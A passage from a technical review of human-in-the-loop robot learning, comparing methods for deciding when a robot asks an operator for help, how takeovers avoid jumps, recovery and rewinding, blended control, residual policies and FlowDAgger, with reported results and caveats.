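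Recalibration can also use up robot time. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) compared their method with three gates that had to be recalibrated on fresh attempts by each new policy. In simulation, they collected 50 extra attempts per round. On a real robot, they had only 20 evaluation attempts per round. This made calibration so unstable that they left those gates out of the real-robot comparison.

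### Measuring progress instead of the policy

Reward-DAgger's gate uses a general-purpose reward model, a network trained on many robot tasks to estimate how much of a task is complete. The model, Robometer-4B, takes the written instruction and the camera images so far and outputs a progress estimate φₜ between 0 and 1. The gate uses no information from inside the policy, so a φₜ of 0.6 means the same amount of progress under a new policy.

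The gate looks for two patterns, a sudden loss of progress and a long period without any. Both tests use the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with their order in time. For n estimates with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is now the difference between an estimate's rank by size and its position in time. Steadily rising progress gives +1, steadily falling progress gives −1, and progress with no clear trend gives a value near 0.

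- **The short window** covers 75 estimates. It fires if ρ < −0.9 and the latest estimate is at least 0.05 below the window's highest.
- **The long window** covers 225 estimates and fires if ρ < 0.

Either window alone can trigger a call to the operator. In the simulation, which runs at 20 steps a second, the windows last 3.75 and 11.25 seconds, and neither can trigger a call until it is full.

The invented traces below use windows of 5 and 10 estimates to keep the arithmetic short.

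| Progress estimates, oldest first | Last 5 | All 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.29, 0.37, 0.46, 0.55, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.43, 0.36 | ρ = −1, drop 0.26 | ρ = 0.39 | Short window fires |
| 0.45, 0.42, 0.48, 0.44, 0.49, 0.41, 0.46, 0.40, 0.47, 0.43 | ρ = 0.30, drop 0.04 | ρ = −0.15 | Long window fires |
| 0.40, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 | ρ = 1, drop 0 | ρ = 1 | Neither fires |

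The first robot might have dropped an object, and the second might be repeatedly missing a grasp. The third is slow, but slow and steady progress never fires the gate because the correlation ignores the size of each step. The minimum drop keeps the gate from firing on a tiny but steady decline, which gives a correlation of −1.

Li and colleagues first tested the gate on four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures in which the gate fires and the share of successes in which it does not. A gate that always fires scores 0.5. On every task, Reward-DAgger's best score was at least 0.96 and higher than that of any of the five other gates.

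This accuracy comes with a delay. On one task, settings with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80 fired on average 18% of the way through a failed episode's time limit, while settings that reached 0.95 fired at 39%. With a 40-second limit, that is about 7 and 16 seconds from the start. Li and colleagues searched 3,600 combinations of settings for their own gate but only 43 thresholds for each of the others. They scored every method on episodes held out from the tuning, which limits this advantage but may not remove it.

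They then chose the 75- and 225-estimate configuration by tuning on four simulated tasks together, and kept it for everything else. On two held-out simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of that achieved by settings tuned for each task. Settings tuned on a single task transferred much less reliably.

In the simulated learning experiments, a trained policy acted as the operator. Unassisted success rose on all four tasks over three rounds, and Reward-DAgger ranked first on two of them. The real experiments used a Franka robot arm, a pretrained VLA and a human operator, who finished the episode after each takeover. The table gives unassisted success before retraining, after one round and after two, with 20 trials each time.

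| Real task | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65, 75, 80% | 65, 70, 55% | 65, 75, 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20, 30, 40% | 20, 25, 25% | 20, 35, 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35, 40, 45% | 35, 35, 50% | 35, 20, 30% |
| Take two objects from a basket | 75, 85, 90% | 75, 70, 80% | 75, 70, 80% |
| Return on human effort, average | 0.60, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.59 |

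Reward-DAgger was the only method that improved on every task in both rounds. Its final total was 51 successes in 80 trials, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger and 42 for ThriftyDAgger. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Return on human effort is the success rate with help available, divided by 1 plus the share of episodes in which the operator intervenes. A robot that calls the operator every time and always succeeds would score 0.5, the same as one that succeeds half the time with no help. Li and colleagues found that the other two gates often fired during successful attempts, which lowered their scores. On the real robot, though, these scores depend on a person's judgement of whether the operator could still have rescued the task when the gate fired.

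The gate also triggers only after something has gone wrong. A robot can repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the long window triggers a request for help, and if the first mistake breaks something, the request comes too late. Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts failures.

### Agents that intervene in the operator's place

A program that detects a stall could also try to fix it. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, do this during reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. Their trigger uses a value function V, trained to rise from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt:

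Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) · Σ γⁱ [e − (Vₜ₋ᵢ − Vₜ₋ᵢ₋₁)]

The sum runs over a window of recent steps. Each bracketed term is the gap between the expected gain e and the actual gain, and γ, which is below 1, gives older steps less weight. When the risk Rₜ is high enough, the agent searches its memory for a similar past failure and a good state that the robot reached afterwards. A recovery policy then moves the robot towards that state.

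Deng and colleagues added this to HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method in which a human corrects the robot during training. Across five tasks, average success rose from 81% to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%. The operator still has to handle failures that are rare, unsafe, or unlike any in the memory.

UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot's main policy improves. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a scheduler alongside the main policy. The scheduler chooses among the main policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and CodePolicy, which carries out a task plan from programmed movements such as reopening the gripper. It picks the option with the highest estimated value after subtracting a penalty for using help. Because the scheduler could keep choosing a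 reliable helper and never test whether the main policy had improved, it regularly runs that policy without help for a stretch. These stretches get longer after repeated good results.

Success averaged 89.7% across five tasks, and people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.8% for UniIntervene. But the robot still received help on 56% of steps, nearly all of it automated. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tested this. Much of the operator's work has therefore moved to whoever designs the programmed movements and plans.

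Lin and colleagues also keep human takeover as a safety override, which people used mostly early in training. An override works only if someone is ready to use it, so the 0.77% leaves out time when people had to pay attention but weren't steering the robot.

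## Taking full control and rewinding before the fix

When an operator takes over, their controller or glove is in a different pose from the robot. If the computer starts copying the operator immediately, the robot lurches to match.

### The jump at the switch

Suppose a gripper is 30 cm above the table when the operator takes over, and the operator's controller is at a height that corresponds to 50 cm. Copying the controller's position would send the gripper up 20 cm at once. The usual remedy is to copy only the movement since the switch:

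target = robot's position at the switch + (hand's position now − hand's position at the switch)

*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a "clutch" on a virtual-reality controller. The operator holds a side button to take control and releases it to return control to the policy. During the takeover, the gripper stays still until the operator's hand moves, then moves by the same amount. For example, if the gripper is at a height of 30 cm and the hand rises 2 cm, the gripper rises to 32 cm.

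Another solution is a motorised device that follows the robot's joints while the policy runs, as the steering wheel turns in a self-driving car, so its pose already matches the robot's when the operator takes over. Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) built a two-way control device for a mobile robot with two arms, which lets the operator take over at any time.

Robot hands make the problem worse because they have many joints and are often holding something. If the operator's hand is relaxed while the robot grips a drill, a robot that copied the hand would let go of the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Their robot has two seven-joint arms and two 21-joint hands. The operator wears motion-capture gloves and takes over with a foot pedal.

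Their method, HandITL, applies the same relative rule to the fingers. Let vᵢ be the vector from the wrist to fingertip i, and let t₀ be the moment of the switch. At each control step, a program looks for robot joint angles that make

vᵢ(t) − vᵢ(t₀)

as similar as possible for the robot and the operator, after scaling for hand size. Other terms bring the thumb and fingertip together when the operator pinches, keep the fingers from colliding and discourage sudden movements.

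To test the switch, operators gripped a drill or a bread clip, let the policy run, and took over three times per trial. With direct copying, the robot often dropped the object or released the drill's trigger, while with HandITL it kept its grasp in nearly all trials. The average jump in the joint command for the bread clip fell by 99.8%, from 0.0438 with direct copying to 0.000068 with HandITL, and the jump for the drill fell by 99.0%. A simpler relative method, which adds changes in the operator's command to the robot's starting pose, cut the bread-clip jump by 86%.

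HandITL's other terms matter more once the operator has control. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, two operators averaged 42.8 seconds with HandITL, 52.9 with direct copying and 56.7 with the simpler relative method. They had one failed grasp with HandITL, eight with direct copying and nine with the simpler relative method. However, they pressed the drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 trials with HandITL, compared with all 10 with direct copying. Relative methods leave the robot's fingers slightly out of line with the operator's, and the operators could not feel the trigger.

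Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, built a cheaper interface for one arm and one hand. The operator moves a cube covered in printed markers, which a single camera tracks, and presses a key to take over. The computer then stores two anchor poses, E₀ for the end of the robot's arm and M₀ for the cube. With each pose written as a matrix of position and orientation, the arm's target is

E = E₀ C⁻¹ M₀⁻¹ M C

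where M is the cube's current pose and C is the fixed offset between the cube's axes and the robot's. Until the cube moves, M₀⁻¹M is the identity matrix and the target is E₀, the arm's current pose.

The anchor covers only the arm. A neural network converts the glove's readings directly into finger angles, so the fingers could presumably still jump. Training this network on all five fingers together had made every grasp look like a pinch, so Han and colleagues first trained it on the four fingers, froze that part and then added the thumb.

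After three rounds, each adding ten new trajectories per task, Han and colleagues' policy pulled a tissue from a packet in 19 of 20 trials and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20. With the same number of trajectories from ordinary demonstrations, it succeeded in 15 trials with the tissue and 7 with the toy. When the interventions were not given extra weight in training, the policy picked up the toy in only 4 of 20 trials.

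### Recover first, then correct

After the switch, the operator controls a robot that is in trouble. The operator can continue the task from there, which is the obvious response, or back the robot out and start that step again.

Hu and colleagues distinguish recovery from correction by the state the operator brings the robot to. If the operator takes over at time t, a recovery segment brings the robot to a state like those the demonstrations visited before t, and a correction segment brings it to a state like those visited after t. This meaning of correction is narrower than the usual one, which covers everything the operator does during the intervention. If a robot misses the collar while putting a shirt on a hanger, pulling the hanger back is recovery, and inserting it again is correction.

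Without instructions, operators rarely recover first. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public set of robot demonstrations, only 3.7% of episodes contained any recovery. In a simulated version of Hu and colleagues' experiment, operators without a rule to follow recorded about three frames of correction per frame of recovery, and about ten in later rounds.

One of RaC's two rules is therefore that the operator must recover and then correct in every intervention. A heat map over the camera image shows the operator where the grippers usually were during the demonstrations.

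The second rule is to end the episode once the intervention is over. In the box-folding example, the policy finished the box after the operator peeled off the spare sheet. Under RaC, the attempt would stop when the operator completed the current step. Anything recorded later would start from a state that the policy and operator had reached together, which the policy might never reach alone. Stopping also leaves more of the data budget for early steps, which the robot has to get right before it can attempt the others. But somebody has to reset the scene more often, and a budget measured in frames doesn't count this work.

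The argument for recovering first is that going back is usually easier to learn than going forward. A hanger can be almost anywhere above the shirt before insertion, but it has to enter the collar in one particular way. A policy therefore needs fairly few examples to learn to pull back, and the movement doesn't have to be very precise. Pulling back returns the policy to a familiar state, where it already has demonstrations of what to do and the new correction adds another. If the operator pushes forward from the bad state instead, the policy has to learn a new and precise movement from an unfamiliar starting point. The argument is much weaker when the mistake has changed the objects permanently, as when the cardboard has torn.

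### RaC's results

Hu and colleagues tested RaC with a two-armed robot. The real-world tasks were hanging a shirt, sealing a container by snapping down four tabs, and packing a burger in a takeaway box, with 60 trials each. The simulated task was assembling blocks, with 100 trials. The training objective was ordinary imitation, so the difference came from the data.

On shirt hanging, RaC's policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at 89 hours. Another, GR-3, reached about 64% with 116 hours, though Hu and colleagues measured that success rate from a published diagram. The 95% interval for RaC's result runs from about 66% to 87%, so its policy may not be the best of the three, but it used far less data than the other two.

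That saving of more than tenfold comes from comparing different laboratories, robots and policies. Hu and colleagues compared RaC with full demonstrations on the same robot and found at least a twofold saving. They did this for only one of the three real tasks, because collecting so many demonstrations for all of them would have taken too many resources. RaC also consistently beat HG-DAgger-style collection, which beat full demonstrations for the same amount of human data.

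In simulation, ending episodes early improved results even without the recovery rule, so part of RaC's lead over HG-DAgger may come from ending episodes early rather than from rewinding.

### What a retry is worth

A policy that can back out of a mistake gets another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the robot always recovers in between, the chance of success within k attempts is

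1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This matters most for tasks with many steps, such as shirt hanging, which has five. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of trials. Allowing one retry per step raises the success rate to 96% for each step and 82% for the whole task.

The formula generously assumes that recovery always succeeds and that attempts fail independently. The table below shows the results for p = 0.4 when each assumption is false. In the last column, the policy succeeds 80% of the time from half of the starting positions and never from the others, so its average success rate on the first attempt is still 40%.

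| Attempts allowed | Independent, recovery always works | Independent, recovery works 80% of the time | Half of the starts are hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 77% | 50% |

Repeated attempts may fail for the same reason. For example, the collar may be folded where the camera cannot see it, or the policy may always aim slightly too far left. Each failed attempt can also push the object into a worse position.

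*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) provides a rough test of rewinding without human help or retraining. In its simulations, a small network predicts failure from the policy's internal signals. When failure looks likely, a controller plays the arm's recent movements backwards and the same policy tries again. On ten long household tasks, this cut the failures of three VLAs by 19% to 48%.

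Landeg and Tambe also varied the number of retreats allowed for the strongest of these policies. It failed in 5.9% of episodes with no retreats and 4.1% with one. If second attempts also failed 5.9% of the time, one retreat would have cut the failure rate to about 0.35%. Allowing five retreats made no clear difference. Reversing the arm does not put displaced objects back, so the policy did not get a clean second attempt. Even so, most of the remaining failures were evidently not chance errors that another attempt would fix.

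*RoboRecover* tested several policies from the same bad states and found that one policy can recover from a state that is difficult for another, so the problem may be the policy that keeps retrying. *CARE* (2026) likewise found that rolling the robot back without further instruction brought only limited gains in simulation, because the policy never learned what to do about the failure. RaC's second phase addresses this by having the operator show how to complete the step.

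Hu and colleagues found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often, and that the two were roughly linearly related. But those policies had trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation does not show how much of the improvement came from retrying and how much from better first attempts.

### Letting the robot rewind itself

Moving the robot back by hand takes time and some skill. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Genie Centurion*, automate it on a two-armed robot made by the company AgiBot. The robot keeps a running record of its last three seconds. One correction goes as follows:

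1. The operator notices a mistake, or a program that checks whether each step is complete asks for help.
2. The operator holds down a button, and the robot moves back through its recorded states until the operator chooses where to stop.
3. The operator may disturb the scene to add variety, then takes over and demonstrates the step correctly.
4. The operator presses another button, and the policy continues.

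The same program lets one person supervise more than one robot.

Training uses only the segments in which the operator had control, so the policy never imitates the rewind. This is the main difference from RaC, where the policy learns the movement back as a skill. Genie Centurion's policy learns to do the step properly from the earlier state, which makes the mistake less likely, but it gets no example of how to recover from the mistake. A three-second rewind is also too short for a mistake that takes longer to show, and rewinding the robot does not put back objects it has disturbed, such as a dropped slice of ham.

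With 100 trajectories each, Genie Centurion scored 0.81 on making a sandwich, compared with 0.45 for ordinary demonstrations, and 0.95 on typing on a small keyboard, compared with 0.10. These scores give partial credit and come from ten trials. They reflect interventions in general, with or without a rewind.

A separate sandwich experiment tested the effect of rewinding. For a policy that initially succeeded 20% of the time, direct intervention from the bad state raised the score to 0.69, while rewinding first raised it only to 0.50. For a policy that started at 80%, direct intervention gave 0.84 and rewinding gave 0.91. Wang and colleagues conclude that a weak policy needs examples of recovering from bad states, while a strong one gains more from clean examples of doing the step correctly the first time. This seems plausible, though the difference between 0.84 and 0.91 is small for ten trials.

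It also fits RaC's results, even though rewinding seems to help in one study and hurt in the other. RaC keeps the recovery motions in the training data, while Genie Centurion's rewind removes them.

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a similar rollback, in which the operator pauses the robot near failure and picks an earlier recorded state. The method keeps the abandoned stretch as an example of what not to do and pairs it with a correction that starts from the same state.

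### Needless backtracking

Recovery data could also teach a robot to back away when nothing is wrong. A hanger that has just missed the collar may look much like one that is about to go in, and the recordings now contain both pulling back and pushing forward from similar-looking positions.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared two ways of collecting corrections. Reactive collection used ordinary human gating, in which the operator could take over after the error. In proactive collection, a headset showed the policy's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds, and the operator took over before the error happened. Reactive recordings therefore contain more recovery from errors.

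After training policies by cloning, they counted the recovery movements that the robot made when there was no error to recover from. In 120 successful episodes for each kind of data, the policies trained on reactive corrections made 214 such movements, or nearly two per episode, while those trained on proactive corrections made 21, or about one every six episodes. None of these operators followed RaC's rules, but RaC deliberately increases the share of recovery in the data, so it may well have the same problem. Hu and colleagues counted recoveries without separating needed from unneeded ones, but they found that RaC's successful runs in simulation took longer than those of the other methods.

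However, removing recovery from the data did not reliably make the policies more successful. The table gives success rates over 25 trials for policies cloned from the original demonstrations and five correction episodes. The mixed data had three reactive episodes and two proactive ones.

| Task | Reactive | Proactive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% |
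| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% |

Training on the mixed data worked best on every task, though with 25 trials some of the gaps could be due to chance. It seems reasonable to keep recovery in the data without letting it dominate, and to count needless recoveries when testing the new policy.

The right amount of recovery probably falls as the policy improves. Landeg and Tambe give a simple way to see why. Let S and F be the shares of episodes in which the policy succeeds and fails without backtracking. If backtracking rescues a fraction c of the failures and ruins a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

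cF − bS

If a policy succeeds 61% of the time, rescuing a fifth of its failures raises its success rate by about 8 percentage points, while ruining 1% of its successes lowers it by only 0.6. If a policy succeeds 99.2% of the time, ruining 1% of its successes lowers the rate by more than rescuing every failure would raise it. The needless recoveries that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues counted did less harm than this, since they all happened in episodes that still succeeded and mainly wasted time.

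## Correcting the robot without taking over

A takeover stops the policy even when its actions were nearly right. The operator can instead leave the policy running and add corrections to its movements, as a driving instructor might push on the wheel while the learner keeps steering.

Whether or not the operator takes over, engineers can use the corrections in two ways. They can retrain the whole policy, or they can freeze it as the base policy and train a residual policy, a small second policy whose output the robot adds to the base policy's action. HG-DAgger combines takeovers with retraining. *Res-HIL* (2026) also has the operator supply the full action, but trains a residual policy on the difference between that action and the base policy's.

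Jiang, Jiang and colleagues used the same corrections to retrain the base policy and to train a residual policy, whose output the robot adds to the base policy's. Suppose the base policy was about to move the gripper 3 cm left, and the operator moved it 1 cm right instead. The retrained policy learns to output 1 cm right, while the residual policy learns to output 4 cm right to offset the base policy's 3 cm left.

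### Blending two commands

Sharing control between a person and a program is an old idea in assistive robotics. Dragan and Srinivasa formalised it as policy blending, as *SAPS* (2026) recounts. In its simplest form, the robot executes

a = (1 − α) · a_policy + α · a_operator

where α is the operator's share of control, between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is a takeover, and at α = 0 the policy acts alone. If the policy commands 4 cm per second to the right and the operator commands 2 cm per second to the left, the gripper moves right at 1 cm per second when α = 0.5, and left at 0.5 cm per second when α = 0.75.

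The training label could be either the operator's command or the executed action, and the better choice is not obvious. Suppose the gripper should stay still, but the policy commands 4 cm per second to the right. With α = 0.5, the operator has to command 4 cm per second to the left to stop it. A policy trained on the operator's command would drift left when it ran alone, so the executed action, zero, is the better label. But if the operator commands only 2 cm per second to the left, the gripper still moves right at 1 cm per second, and the executed action includes part of the policy's error.

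In BlenDAgger, Smith and colleagues retrain the whole policy on the executed action, which blends the operator's command with the policy's. On a simulated coffee-making task, this gave success rates of 8%, 15% and 27% over three rounds. When they still executed the blend but trained only on the operator's command, the rates were 0%, 5% and 23%.

BlenDAgger also reduces the label problem by giving the operator a larger share during disagreements. It sets α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, since people rarely control all of these at once. Three quantities determine the operator's share:

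- **S**, the similarity in direction between the two commands, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).
- **C**, the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1, which falls as the current observation gets further from the training data.
- **M**, how hard the operator pushes, from 0 to 1.

The policy's target share is then

1 − α = f(S, M) · f(C, M), with f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

If the operator pushes gently (M = 0.3) in the policy's own direction (S = 1) and the policy is confident (C = 0.9), the policy keeps 64% of the control (0.88 × 0.73). Its share falls below 0.1% if the same gentle push is at right angles to the policy's command (S = 0), or if the operator pushes firmly (M = 0.8) in the policy's direction. The computer averages each new target with the previous share, so control changes over several steps. Trained operators ended up with half the control on average.

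### BlenDAgger against hard switching

Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger on a real robot arm over five rounds, collecting 15 episodes per round. The final BlenDAgger policies succeeded in 50% of trials at scooping almonds, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger, and in 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 40%. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so the differences are seven and six successes. Both operators were also authors on the paper and almost certainly knew which method they were using.

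In simulation, BlenDAgger led 27% to 19% at making coffee and 12% to 5% at thawing food in a microwave. Both methods levelled off at about 90% on a simpler pick-and-place task.

Operators intervened for about as many steps with BlenDAgger as with HG-DAgger, so BlenDAgger's lead probably doesn't come from extra corrections. BlenDAgger's changes of control were 57% smoother, even though HG-DAgger also smoothed the start of each takeover. Its corrected movements were also 14% closer to the policy's existing training data, which probably made them easier to learn.

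The exact formula for α seems to matter less for learning than blending itself. On the coffee task, a fixed α of 0.5 reached 15% in the third round, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger. But with the fixed blend, the robot took 1.15 seconds to move roughly as the operator commanded, compared with 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger. That delay could be serious if the robot is about to hit something.

In a study with 14 novices, participants completed the tasks faster and intervened for fewer steps with BlenDAgger than with HG-DAgger. They did not report a lower workload or notice the smoother transitions. Policies trained on their BlenDAgger data outperformed those trained on their HG-DAgger data in three of four comparisons.

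### Residual policies and TRANSIC

An early robot-arm system that stored human corrections in a residual policy dealt with the gap between simulation and reality. A policy trained in simulation often fails on a real robot because friction, camera images and motor behaviour all differ. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, had an operator watch such a policy on a real arm and take over with a 3D mouse when it went wrong. The residual policy learned the difference between the robot's joint positions before and after the operator's input. After training, the robot executes

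a = a_base + g · a_residual

where g is a learned switch, either 0 or 1, that predicts whether a correction is needed. When g is 0, the base policy acts alone.

The tasks were four steps in assembling a small table, such as inserting a leg and screwing it in. The operators made 1,043 corrections over 227 trajectories. In another experiment, Jiang, Wang and colleagues enlarged five differences between simulation and reality, including camera errors and a weakened controller. TRANSIC succeeded in 77% of trials on average, compared with 18% for the best alternative, which retrained the whole policy and gave extra weight to the interventions. The researchers think retraining erased much of what the policy had learned in simulation.

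TRANSIC still relies on full takeovers. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the operator instead uses the 3D mouse to add an adjustment to the running policy's action. The method again learns when to apply the residual, and limits it to combinations of joint movements based on the human corrections.

### CR-DAgger: pushing the arm by hand

A person using a mouse or joystick can't feel what the robot is touching, which matters when an error of a few millimetres jams a part. In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (CR-DAgger), Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fitted a handle to the end of a robot arm. The operator uses the handle to push the arm while the policy keeps running.

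Correcting the robot without taking over requires a compliant controller, which lets the arm give way under force. The arm behaves like a spring centred on the position the policy commands. The stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves the arm 1 cm. The operator can feel the arm pull toward the commanded position, and when the push ends, the arm returns smoothly to the policy's path.

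A button on the handle marks the start and end of each correction. The computer records the policy's command, the motion the operator added, and the readings of a force sensor. The force readings are needed because position alone would be misleading. If the operator helps press a book against a shelf, a policy that copies only the position may reach the same place without pressing hard enough.

The residual policy therefore outputs two things: a change to the base policy's position and orientation, and the force and torque that the robot should feel from its surroundings. Three loops run at different speeds:

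1. About once a second, the base policy looks at the camera images and plans the next 3.2 seconds of positions.
2. About 50 times a second, the residual policy reads the images and forces and outputs a tenth of a second of adjustments.
3. The compliant controller combines the positions and forces and commands the arm 500 times a second.

The residual policy can react to contact in the time between the base policy's plans, when the base policy can't. It reuses the base policy's image encoder and has only about 2 megabytes of trainable weights.

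Training on corrections alone could make the residual policy interfere where the base policy was doing well. For the book task, Xu and colleagues also trained on the steps without corrections, labelled as zero change. For the belt task, where the base policy was weaker, the operator held the handle throughout 15 of the 50 episodes and marked everything as a correction, even when the change was close to zero.

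### Books and belts

In the first task, the robot slides a fork-shaped tool under one or two books lying on a shelf, tips them up, and presses them against the shelf wall until they stand. In the second, it stretches a thin belt around two pulleys. Xu and colleagues trained each base policy on 150 demonstrations, then collected 50 episodes for each correction method and tested every resulting policy in 20 trials.

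The workshop version of *Compliant Residual DAgger* reports that, before any corrections, the base policies succeeded 40% of the time with the books and 20% with the belt.

| Training method | Books, takeovers | Books, pushes | Belt, takeovers | Belt, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on all data | 40% | 55% | 0% | 25% |
| Fine-tune on corrections only | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual policy without force | 50% | 35% | 20% | 50% |
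| Residual policy with force | 55% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, the improvement on the two tasks is over 60%. This must mean percentage points, because going from 40% to 100% is a relative increase of 150%. The gains in the workshop version are slightly smaller, at 60 points for the books and 50 for the belt.

Retraining on the 150 demonstrations and 50 correction episodes together produced steady movements, but the corrections had little influence. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone made the robot move erratically and took it into unfamiliar positions. Adding a penalty for straying from the original behaviour made the movements less erratic, but the robot's success rate remained low.

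The table does not show that residual policies are generally better than retraining. Without force, the residual policy trained on pushes succeeded with the books 35% of the time, less often than the base policy and much less often than the retrained one. On the belt, it succeeded 50% of the time, the same as retraining with a fresh set of full demonstrations. Most of CR-DAgger's lead came from combining pushes with force, and the retrained policies had no force readings. In the longer version of the paper, adding force readings to the belt's base policy raised its success rate from 15.6% to 43.8% without any corrections.

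The method also needed tuning. Giving the residual policy the base policy's action as an extra input raised success with the books from 75% to 100% but lowered it with the belt from 70% to 25%. Xu and colleagues reported the better version for each task. Sampling the moments just after the start of a correction four times as often raised success with the books from 70% to 100%.

Updating the residual policy frequently made it worse. When Xu and colleagues trained it on 20 episodes and then updated it after every ten more, the operator had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final policy failed every book trial. A single update on all 50 episodes gave the 100% result, although two large batches worked better for the belt task.

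CR-DAgger only imitates the operator's pushes. *ForceRFT* (2026) also uses force readings to correct a frozen VLA, but it trains the residual policy on both human corrections and the outcomes of the robot's own attempts.

### FlowDAgger: changing the noise instead of the action

A residual policy can add any movement, including one that the base policy would never make. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen et al., 2026) avoids this by leaving the base model frozen and changing its input noise. The method works with diffusion policies and with the many VLAs that also turn random noise into an action chunk step by step. For a given observation, the starting noise determines the action, so the method can select an action by choosing the noise.

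Let x₀ be the starting noise and x₁₀ the finished action chunk. The model computes each step as

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ)

where Δt = 0.1 and v is the output of the frozen network, which also depends on the observation and the step number. The operator takes over in the usual way and supplies a corrective action. The computer then has to find the noise that would have produced this action. It works backwards with

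xₖ = xₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(xₖ)

which has the unknown xₖ on both sides. So it starts by guessing that xₖ equals xₖ₊₁, calculates the right-hand side, puts the answer back in, and repeats this five times for each step.

For example, if v(x) = 2 − x, going forwards from x = 1 gives 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. Going backwards from 1.1 gives 1.01 after the first calculation, 1.001 after the second and 1.0001 after the third, quickly approaching the true value of 1. This works as long as v does not change too sharply with x.

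The noise must be recovered accurately because robot actions are small numbers and errors build up over ten steps. In a simulated assembly task, a policy trained on noise from the five-repeat method succeeded 87% of the time. With a single calculation per step, the success rate was 59%, lower than the unmodified model's 64%. Recovering the noise for one action chunk takes about half a second.

A small noise policy then learns to predict the recovered noise from the observation, and its output replaces the random noise at deployment. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the robot's own successful attempts, so the noise policy keeps the model's behaviour where it already works.

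Murray and colleagues used FlowDAgger to adapt π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to 12 simulated tasks, with 50 extra episodes for each. Average success rose from 53% to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on 50 new demonstrations reached 71%. With the same kind of human corrections as FlowDAgger, training a small set of added weights inside the model reached 68%, and a residual policy reached 64%. The residual policy did best on one task, turning a door lock, where they think a small, consistent adjustment was enough. It had no force readings, which CR-DAgger uses, so its results are weak evidence of how CR-DAgger would perform.

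On real robots, FlowDAgger used 5 to 20 intervention episodes per task. Average success over eight tasks was 48% for the frozen model, 65% after full fine-tuning and 77% with FlowDAgger. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, where success rose from 13% to 80% with ten episodes. Full fine-tuning was slightly better at stacking Jenga blocks (90% versus 86%), and the two methods tied at pushing a button. Murray and colleagues did not test a residual policy on the real robots.

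### Matching the method to the mistake

CR-DAgger works best for small contact errors, provided the robot has a force sensor and a compliant controller. The operator has to stand next to the robot and hold the handle, which takes more effort than remote control and may be unsafe with a large or fast arm.

**When the policy's plan is wrong**, the operator usually needs to take over and the policy needs to be retrained. If the policy reaches for an object 20 cm from the right one, an operator using CR-DAgger's handle would have to apply about 200 newtons to hold the arm over the right object. The residual policy would then have to learn to cancel and replace the base policy's whole movement. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting corrections for a residual policy only once the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. FlowDAgger can also only produce actions that the frozen model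 is capable of, but it could help when the model can make the right plan and rarely does.

**Hands with many joints** are difficult to correct by pushing, because one handle cannot guide 20 or more finger joints. Gloves and takeovers are more practical for the fingers, while the operator and the policy can still share control of the arm. Smith and colleagues note that HandITL adds the operator's wrist movement to the policy's. They also describe a system in which the operator moves the arm and the policy controls the hand. Engineers can still store a glove takeover as a residual, as *Res-HIL* does with full human actions.

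**Limited computing power** favours residual policies and FlowDAgger because both leave the large model unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained and ran CR-DAgger on one desktop graphics card. Adapting π0.5 with FlowDAgger takes about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, the same as running it. But FlowDAgger needs access to the model's noise input, whereas blending needs only the final action.

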